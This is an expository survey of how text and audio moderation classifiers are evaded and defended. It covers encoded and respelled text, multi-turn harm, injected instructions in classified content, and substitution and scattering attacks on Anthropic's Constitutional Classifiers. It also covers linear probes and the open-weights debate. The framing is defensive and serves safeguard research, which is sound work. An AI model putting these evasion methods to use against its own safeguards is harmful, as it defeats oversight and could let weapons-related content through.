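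Training a classifier on harmful and harmless requests with the same framing, as HaloGuard does, keeps it from judging a request by its framing alone. This training can't resolve cases where the same words could come from a criminal or a professional. For those, the operator needs other information, such as who holds the account or what the chatbot answered.

### Altered spelling and encoded text

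A language model processes text as tokens, and an unusual spelling or a look-alike character produces tokens that were rare in its training data. People can often still read the word, and a large chatbot may recover the meaning because it was trained on far more text than a small classifier.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) measures this effect with matched pairs of Chinese messages, one original and one with altered characters. The alterations lowered the accuracy of 12 language models acting as moderators by 6.1 points on average. The average drop stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points when any one model was left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single weak model. The moderators missed more harmful messages and also wrongly flagged more harmless ones, which would affect people who write with unusual characters for fun.

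Encoded text is even harder to classify because no recognisable words remain. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on encoded requests and the reasoning and answers that followed, and found that none performed well. Llama Guard 2 had F1 scores between 41% and 55%. The two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard scored 0% on the reasoning, meaning they correctly flagged none of the harmful examples.

The simplest defence is to normalise the input, which means converting it to plain text before classifying it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without this step and all 100 with it. Normalising takes very little computation, but it only works for encodings that the software recognises. It can also change the meaning of the text. For example, stripping accents turns some words into others in languages such as Czech. An operator can avoid part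 of that problem by classifying both the original and the converted text.

The same classifier missed all 60 prompts from another kind of attack at its default threshold of 0.25. *Reflex-Guard* reports that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But it also reports that most of the 60 scored about 0.02, which is below both thresholds. The two statements can't both be right, so an operator can't count on a lower threshold to solve the problem.

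Developers can also train classifiers on altered text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes 20 alterations that work in any script and 11 more for the Latin alphabet. The software applies one of them to a copy of each translated prompt, harmful or harmless, and limits how many examples each alteration can contribute in each language. Without that limit, the training data would repeat the same subjects with different alterations and cover fewer subjects overall.

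### Long texts and harm spread over several messages

Classifiers are usually trained on short inputs. HaloGuard 1.0 processes at most 1,200 tokens at a time, and if software cuts off longer input, the text past the limit goes unchecked. To avoid this, HaloGuard's developers divide the text into overlapping windows, classify each one and flag the whole text if any window is unsafe.

Each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate for one window is $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text with $n$ windows is

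$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The *HaloGuard 1.0* report estimates that a text of 10,000 tokens needs about four windows of 4,096 tokens. The released software uses windows of 1,200 tokens that advance by 256 at a time, so it needs 36. At HaloGuard's benchmark false positive rate of 4.3%, the chance of a false alarm would be 16% for four windows and 79% for 36 if each window's result were independent. The real figures will be lower because overlapping windows share much of their text and tend to produce the same verdict. Even so, a threshold that suits short messages may be far too low for long documents.

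HaloGuard 2.0, which checks responses, was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it reads one window at the start and one at the end, which together cover about twice that length. An operator whose chatbot writes responses longer than the two windows cover would need to add windows for the middle.

Splitting a long text into windows helps a classifier find a harmful passage, but it doesn't help much if no single window contains enough to look harmful. Checking messages one at a time has the same weakness when each message in a conversation is acceptable alone. Under its standard instructions, HaloGuard 1.0 gives a verdict on only the user's last message, and Astroware warns that a safe prompt can become unsafe in the context of earlier ones. Sending the classifier the whole conversation would help, but it takes more computation and makes the input longer than many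 classifiers have been trained to handle. Young tested the ten models only on single messages, so the results probably understate how much harm they would miss in real conversations.

### Less-tested languages

In languages with little training data, classifiers learn from fewer examples of how people express harm, and developers have fewer tests to reveal what the classifiers miss. One result is Llama Guard 4's low recall outside English. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 seems to do better. Astroware reports that it missed 0.3% of harmful prompts in English, 5.8% in Indic languages and 8.7% in Southeast Asian languages.

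Astroware concludes that the model's ability to detect harm transfers well between languages. But the model also flagged most of the harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, so the low miss rates partly reflect a general tendency to answer "unsafe". Raising the threshold until false alarms were as rare as in English would make the classifier miss more harmful prompts. Messages that mix two languages are another gap, because each of HaloGuard's translated training examples is in only one language.

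The obvious remedy is more training data in the languages concerned. Lenin and colleagues trained a separate version of HaloGuard 2.0 on more than a million conversations in 17 languages. It scored an F1 of 83.1 on chatbot responses from PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. They checked that the training and test sets shared no prompt-and-response pairs, but both sets come from the same project. The test therefore measures how well the model handles new examples of a familiar kind better than it measures how well the model handles what people actually write in those 17 languages.

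### Text that addresses the classifier

A classifier built from a language model receives its instructions and the content it must classify as one stream of text. If the content contains instructions, the model may follow them instead of classifying them.

A related failure occurs when the classifier treats a prompt as a request to itself and answers it instead of classifying it. In Young's test, Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained harmful material, and software that only looks for the word "unsafe" might let the original prompt through as well. An operator can prevent this failure by never letting the model write freely and comparing only the probabilities of its two label tokens, although text in the prompt can still shift those probabilities.

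Training can teach a model which part of the input to obey, but fine-tuning for classification can weaken that ability. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) shows this in tests of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot. When the system message forbade a phrase, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss resisted users' attempts to make it write the phrase 79% of the time, and the safeguard version did so 64% of the time. When the rule was in the developer message, which ranks below the system message, the figures fell to 66% and 44%. If the same holds for moderation, operators of the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model would do better to put the policy in the system message.

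An encoder like Opir produces only scores, so it can't start answering a request, but instructions in the text can still influence those scores. To prepare Opir for this, Stepanov and Smechov inserted distracting instructions into some training texts while keeping the correct labels.

### Training on difficult examples

Most developers respond to evasion by finding texts that their classifier gets wrong and training it on similar ones. This can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When HaloGuard 2.0 flagged too many safe responses, Lenin and colleagues first relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier had started to treat whole subjects as safe.

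The later corrections paired each safe response with a harmful one on the same prompt. These pairs reduced the share of harmful responses that the classifier missed on Aegis 2.0 from 23.9% to 7.9%. The false positive rate was already very high and barely changed, from 27.7% to 27.0%.

On WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial conversations, the finished model still missed 30.1% of harmful responses. Its false positive rate there was only 4.9%, so a lower threshold might catch more, but it would add to the false alarms on Aegis 2.0. Lenin and colleagues had used errors on both benchmarks to plan the corrections, which favoured the model, so the high miss rate is strong evidence of a real weakness.

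Small models may have less capacity to learn difficult cases along with ordinary ones. On ToxicChat's test for jailbreaks, the largest Opir model scored 66 and the smallest only 4, although both had hard examples in their training data. The score averages F1 for harmful and harmless items. To score 4, the smallest model must have wrongly flagged nearly all the harmless items, because these are the majority and a model that missed every jailbreak would still do well on them. An operator who saw only the smallest model's recall might therefore think it was very robust.

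### Judging the prompt and response together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts with one model and responses with another, which saw only the response. Attackers exploited this separation by having the chatbot replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so the response looked harmless without the prompt that explained the substitutions. Attackers also scattered a request across a long prompt, so its meaning became clear only once the chatbot started to answer.

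Cunningham and colleagues describe a replacement called an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the response alongside the prompt while the chatbot is writing the response. Anthropic compared it with the earlier design by paying people to look for attacks that worked on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of eight test questions. The table includes two later systems, which combine a first check that takes little compute with a stronger second one.

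| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

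Judging both sides together more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities and also lowered refusals, but it used 50% more computing power. The drop in vulnerabilities could easily be luck, because 226,000 attempts produced two and would have produced only about four at the old rate. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about 19 at the old rate, which is stronger evidence that the rate fell. But the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the test questions and payments along the way, so the classifiers may not account for the whole improvement.

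The bounty results also aren't an upper limit on what determined attackers can do. Nobody in the programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the pair of exchange classifiers, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Many open classifiers, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, already read the prompt along with the response, so they don't have the exact flaw that Anthropic fixed. But a classifier that reads both may judge the prompt and largely ignore the response, as HaloGuard 2.0's first version illustrates.

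Tests of a complete system can also give a classifier too much credit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail come from the guardrail itself. If a chatbot would refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests on its own, and the system with a classifier refuses 95, the classifier accounts for at most five of those refusals. A fair test therefore needs a run without the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports such a run for the first-generation classifiers. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, so the classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

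### Combining models that make different mistakes

A second classifier helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Two models with similar training often fail on the same texts, so Anthropic looked for a different kind of signal. Its newest system uses a linear probe on the protected chatbot's activations, the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it processes text. The probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers. If the chatbot has decoded a disguised request, the probe can use that decoded meaning, which a separate classifier may have missed.

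Probes also add very little computation, because they reuse activations the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The software then combines the raw scores of the two:

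$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe and exchange classifier together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone, and fewer than two ordinary classifiers together. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two ordinary classifiers, which would explain the advantage. The probe alone flagged more harmless science questions, but the second check can clear many of them. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

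An operator that runs an open-weight chatbot could train a probe in the same way. Users of a hosted chatbot can't, because they have no access to its activations, and a forum that moderates messages between people has no chatbot to probe. These users and forums could instead combine two classifiers of different designs, such as an encoder and a policy-adaptive language model.

The rule for combining classifiers affects both recall and false positives. Suppose two classifiers each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Flagging a message if either classifier does raises recall to 96% but doubles the false positive rate to about 2%. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, the share of flags that are correct falls from 29% to 20%. Averaging the scores, as Anthropic does, usually adds fewer false positives, because a confident "safe" score from one model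 can offset a weak "unsafe" score from the other.

### The argument over publishing the weights

Published weights make evasion easier to practise. Someone with a copy of a classifier can test disguises on it quickly and as often as they like, without leaving a record or risking a ban. Anthropic's testers needed an estimated 1,736 hours for 198,000 attempts on its newest system, or about 32 seconds each. At the speed that Stepanov and Smechov report, the smallest Opir model could classify the same number of 1,024-token texts in under seven minutes. A person with the weights can also calculate which changes to a text would lower its score, which is much harder to do from verdicts alone. Developers can't recall a published model, so a flaw remains in every copy that an operator doesn't replace.

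The main argument on the other side is that secrecy is weak protection. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A classifier has no key, and attackers can still find a hosted classifier's hidden weaknesses by trial and error. If a classifier is safe only while nobody studies it, its operator has little idea how safe it is.

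Outsiders can also report what they find. Young tested only open models because the terms of commercial services restrict adversarial testing. Operators of Qwen3Guard or WildGuard therefore know that the models may catch less than half of the harm in unfamiliar prompts, but customers of commercial services have no comparable figures. Before publishing, Young notified organisations that used the tested models. The published findings leave out the detailed prompts, so they can help defenders without giving attackers prompts to reuse. The developers of open models can act on such reports. Lenin and colleagues run weekly attacks on the two HaloGuard models together and record which model should have stopped each attack that succeeds.

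Operators with the weights can make repairs themselves. Opir's software includes an optional method for training a copy on an operator's own policies without losing what the model already does well. The method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error $L_{\text{new}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before retraining, and $F_i$ estimates how much the model's earlier abilities depend on that parameter. Training can then change unimportant parameters freely but keeps important ones close to their old values.

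A private copy's thresholds and some of its verdicts will differ from those of the public version, so an attacker can no longer be sure that a disguise that works offline will work on the platform. The protection is partial, because a lightly retrained copy is likely to miss many of the same disguises as the original. Retraining on disguises found on the platform should help more than changing the model only to make it different.

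For everyday moderation of insults, spam or fraud, the case for open weights is stronger than the case against. One message that slips through does limited damage, users can report it, and the operator can retrain the classifier. Small services also gain a filter they could not otherwise afford or inspect. The balance changes where a single success could be catastrophic, as with instructions for weapons, because an attacker needs only one disguised request to get through and later repairs don't undo the harm. An operator there can still use an open classifier as one layer, but has good reason to watch for accounts that keep trying and to add layers that attackers can't test their attempts against, such as a private classifier or a probe.

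## Audio that evades classifiers, and what reduces it

Moderating speech can go wrong in more places than moderating text. A pipeline that transcribes speech first can get a word wrong before the text reaches its classifier. An audio-native classifier doesn't need a transcript, but it receives the sound in short clips, along with any background noise. Some of these failures are ordinary errors that affect people who aren't trying to evade the classifier. In deliberate evasion, someone alters the sound so that the classifier passes it but listeners can still understand it.

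| Where it fails | Ordinary error | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Noise hides a word | A speaker disguises a word that listeners still recognise |
| The sound itself | A poor microphone distorts a voice | Someone alters a recording in a way that people barely notice |
| Short clips | A sentence crosses the boundary between two clips | A speaker spreads a threat over several minutes |
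| Language | A bilingual speaker changes language out of habit | A speaker changes to a language the classifier handles badly |
| Outside the words | A gunshot leaves no trace in a transcript | A speaker threatens someone through tone alone |

An average error rate is a reasonable guide to ordinary speech, but people who want to evade a classifier look for the exceptions. VoiceSHIELD, the small open-weight classifier for voice assistants, missed 2.3% of malicious clips in its developers' test. If someone made 30 unrelated attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one would pass is

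$$1-(1-0.023)^{30} \approx 50\%$$

On a live service, a failed attempt may lead to a warning or a ban, which limits how often someone can try.

### How lost words limit recall

One misheard word can change a verdict. *Do You See What I See?* gives the example of a speech recogniser that writes "born" for "porn". If $d$ is the share of violations in which the transcript loses the decisive word, and $r$ is the text classifier's recall on the rest, then

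$$\text{recall} = (1-d) \times r$$

Suppose a platform has 1,000 spoken violations and transcription drops the decisive word in 100 of them. Even a perfect text classifier could catch only 900, so recall can't exceed 90%. A classifier with 90% recall on the remaining transcripts would catch 810. Harm that isn't in the words lowers the limit further, because transcripts don't contain it.

The limit is less strict when a violation contains several clues. If a recogniser misses each of two telling words 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it misses both 1% of the time. A burst of noise often covers neighbouring words, so the real figure would be higher.

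Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the speaker said:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Ranjan and colleagues give a word error rate of 8% to 12% as typical for noisy speech. This rate differs from $d$ because it counts every word equally, whether it is "the" or part of a threat. Correcting the faulty transcripts in Bell and colleagues' study improved the text classifiers only slightly, so most of the errors evidently didn't affect the decisive words. Bell and colleagues caution that better transcription might help more in languages where speech recognition is worse.

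### Noise, accents and overlapping speech

Fast speech can reduce speech recognisers' accuracy more than noise does. *PAREDA* (2026) tested recognisers on research discussions between people with different accents. Adding white noise or playing the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed made every recogniser much less accurate. With noise, Whisper's error rate ranged from 14.7% to 22.5% across five groups of speakers. Speeding up the recordings raised error rates even more, and the mix of accents then made little difference. Sped-up playback isn't quite the same as a person talking quickly, but the result suggests that a recogniser tested on calm conversation may do much worse on excited game chat.

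The best figures for a complete moderation system come from Kang and colleagues' noise test of AudioGuard. AudioGuard lost 3.9 points, which means it made about a quarter more errors. Gemini 3 lost only 0.2 points and GPT-Audio 1.5, but both already got about two-thirds of the clips wrong without noise, so their scores had less room to fall. The test used only ten noise recordings, and Kang and colleagues don't state how loud the noise was. It also didn't include people talking over each other, which is common in voice chat.

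VoiceSHIELD's only false alarm was on a clip with a non-native accent and two people speaking at once. Most of the clips it missed had heavy background noise, but the paper doesn't report how many test clips were noisy, so the miss rate in noise is unknown. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the effects of telephone compression, poor microphones or echoes, and did not document the accents in their training data.

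Some large models cope well with steady noise. *AudioJudge* (2025) had the closed model GPT-4o-Audio compare pairs of spoken answers, then added noise until the speech was about 1.26 times as powerful as the noise. The model kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts, depending on the original verdict, while random choice would have kept about 33%. But an unchanged verdict may still be wrong, and moderation sometimes depends on a single word, while choosing the better answer may not.

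### Harm that no single clip contains

In their tests of Roblox's classifier, Liu and colleagues divided long recordings into 15-second windows that didn't overlap. They scored each window separately and kept the highest score in each category:

$$s = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

Suppose a speaker pressures another player over a minute, and the four windows score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for bullying. The recording scores 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag it, although a person who heard the whole minute might have no doubt that it was bullying. Overlapping windows would help with a sentence that crosses a boundary, but not with harm that builds up slowly. Roblox designed the released model for segments of up to 15 seconds and warns that it may be less accurate on longer ones, so longer windows aren't a simple fix.

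People have trouble judging short clips too. Bell and colleagues used recordings of two to eight seconds, many of which cut off a speaker mid-sentence. After the first round, all three annotators agreed on only 66% of the toxicity labels. Even after discussion, they couldn't judge 40 of the 1,954 clips, including one in which an insult might have been a joke. A classifier given the same few seconds can't recover the missing context.

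Similarly, neither Roblox's results nor those of Kang and colleagues show how often a classifier misses harm when a speaker changes language within a clip. Roblox reports recall for each language at a threshold chosen for that language, but a clip that mixes two languages has no threshold of its own. Kang and colleagues translated whole lines into each language for their benchmark.

### Recordings altered on purpose

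Changes too small to notice at any one point in a clip can add up to a large change in a classifier's score, because the score depends on so many numbers. A 15-second clip at the sample rate Roblox requires, 16,000 numbers per second, has 240,000 of them.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on three public collections of recordings designed to get past the safeguards of audio chatbots. Other researchers made the collections, though Kang and Li also worked on one of them, AdvWave. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of figures measure only whether the verdict on the words was right, while the last also requires the right label for the voice or sound.

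| Test set | AudioGuard, words | Gemini 3, words | GPT-Audio, words | AudioGuard, words and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 89.3 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 84.9 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 74.3 |
| AdvWave | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

AudioGuard has no advantage over the general-purpose models when judging the words alone. The perfect scores on AdvWave may also be weak evidence of accuracy, because the set consists of attacks and a program that flagged everything would probably do as well.

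AudioSafetyBench, the team's own benchmark, comes closer to a test of evasion. Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if ordinary moderation of its transcript failed to flag it and a person confirmed that it broke the policy. AudioGuard still classified the words correctly in 95.9% of the clips with ElevenLabs voices and in nearly as many of the main speech set, half of which may be harmless. This is good evidence that AudioGuard catches harmful content that a standard text filter misses. However, the team selected clips that got past other systems, and an attacker would look for ones that get past AudioGuard itself.

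GuardReasoner-Omni's near-perfect score on Jailbreak-AudioBench is even harder to interpret, because Zhu and colleagues trained it partly on data from the same source. Qwen3-Omni did equally well in their test, but it judged only 62% of the clips correctly when Kang and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of the same name. The two teams must have used different clips, instructions or scoring, so a score on this benchmark means little without those details.

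The developers of VoiceSHIELD, GuardReasoner-Omni and Roblox's classifier have published no test in which people tried to evade those classifiers in particular. Roblox's documentation for its newest version reports no test on altered audio, not even audio with added noise. The open-weight model SALMONN-Guard is a partial exception. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on recordings that deliberately mix harmful and harmless sound. Of these, 11% got past it according to the paper's results table, and about 20% according to its abstract.

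### Training on distorted audio

Developers can prepare a classifier for bad recordings by training it on them. Training AudioGuard's text classifier on texts that had been converted to speech and transcribed back cut errors by about a third on the main speech set, and from 6.8% to 4.1% on the ElevenLabs voices. That is a large gain for a method that needs no new human labels. However, the transcription errors came from synthetic speech, and a speech recogniser may make different mistakes when real people mumble or interrupt each other.

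Adding noise to the training audio has a less consistent effect. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained several models to recognise spoken commands and found that noise in the training data made them more robust in some configurations but not in all. Operators should therefore test a retrained classifier on the kinds of noise its users have. As with disguised text, developers need to distort harmless examples too, or the classifier may treat poor sound quality as a sign of abuse.

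### Using the sound and the transcript together

An audio-native classifier might catch a violation after the transcript has lost the decisive word. Suppose the transcript pipeline in the earlier example, with a recall of 81%, runs alongside an audio classifier with a recall of 61%, the figure Roblox reports for its newest version. If their misses are independent and the platform flags a clip when either system does, the combined recall is

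$$1-(1-0.81)(1-0.61) \approx 93\%$$

Using both systems also increases false alarms, as it does with two text classifiers. If each system has a 1% false positive rate and 1% of clips are abusive, the share of flags that are correct falls from 45% for the pipeline alone to 32% for the pair. The real gain in recall would also be smaller, because noise that hides a word from the speech recogniser often hides it from the audio classifier. Roblox's model is especially likely to share the pipeline's mistakes because it was trained mostly on labels based on transcripts.

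The published comparisons suggest that using sound helps more with false alarms than with missed violations. Bell and colleagues compared two versions of the MuTox classifier, one that used only the transcript and one that also used the recording. The version with the recording was much more precise and less likely to flag a clip wrongly for mentioning women or Muslims. But it had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers in the study, so it also missed many violations. In an earlier test, *Seamless* (2023) found that, at the same precision, MuTox's recall was more than 8% higher when it worked from transcripts than directly from speech. The results varied by language, and averaged over 21 languages, the two methods were about equally good at ranking toxic clips above harmless ones.

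These tests used ordinary speech, so they don't show how well a combination resists evasion. In principle, a disguise that fools a speech recogniser may not fool a model that analyses the sound itself, so someone trying to evade detection would have to fool both. An operator who relies on that advantage should choose an audio classifier whose labels came from people who listened to the recordings.

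### Longer context

The evidence for longer context comes from text chat. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang and Grenon-Godbout, 2023) describes ToxBuster, which classifies each line of game chat using earlier lines and information about the chat. It consistently did better than conventional toxicity classifiers in several games. The second version of Roblox's text classifier for personal information also classifies each message using the surrounding conversation, partly to catch users who piece together personal details between them.

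In voice chat, an operator could keep a running transcript and have a text classifier read the last few minutes, though the transcript would still contain the speech recogniser's errors. Storing each window's score and looking more closely when several moderate scores occur close together would take less computation. For example, four scores of 0.3 or 0.4 in a minute would trigger a check, even though none passes the threshold. Either method requires the platform to keep more data about private conversations, and the operator would need to measure how many extra false alarms it causes.

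### Human review of reports

Users' reports can reveal harm that a classifier missed. When Yang and Grenon-Godbout set ToxBuster's threshold so that 90% of its flags were correct, it flagged 82.1% of the players whom others had reported for their chat. It did not flag the other 18%, although some of those reports may have been mistaken. The classifier also found toxic players whom nobody had reported, adding another 6%.

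Reviewing only the clips a classifier is unsure about is a weaker safeguard. Ranjan and colleagues recommend human review for VoiceSHIELD scores between 0.4 and 0.6. But lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only reduced the share of malicious clips missed from 2.3% to 1.6%. About two-thirds of the missed clips scored below 0.1, so they would never reach a reviewer under this rule. A listener's report could still alert a moderator to such a clip, if the platform had kept the recording. Reports are less useful when the only listener is a willing participant or a child who doesn't recognise the danger.

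Reviewers also need the audio, because a transcript can contain the same error that made the classifier miss the harmful speech. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021), a study of community voice forums, suggests highlighting the words with the lowest recognition confidence so that moderators can find and correct mistakes quickly. Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators rely mainly on the audio. In their own reviews, many clips that seemed ambiguous became clearer when annotators listened to the original recording.
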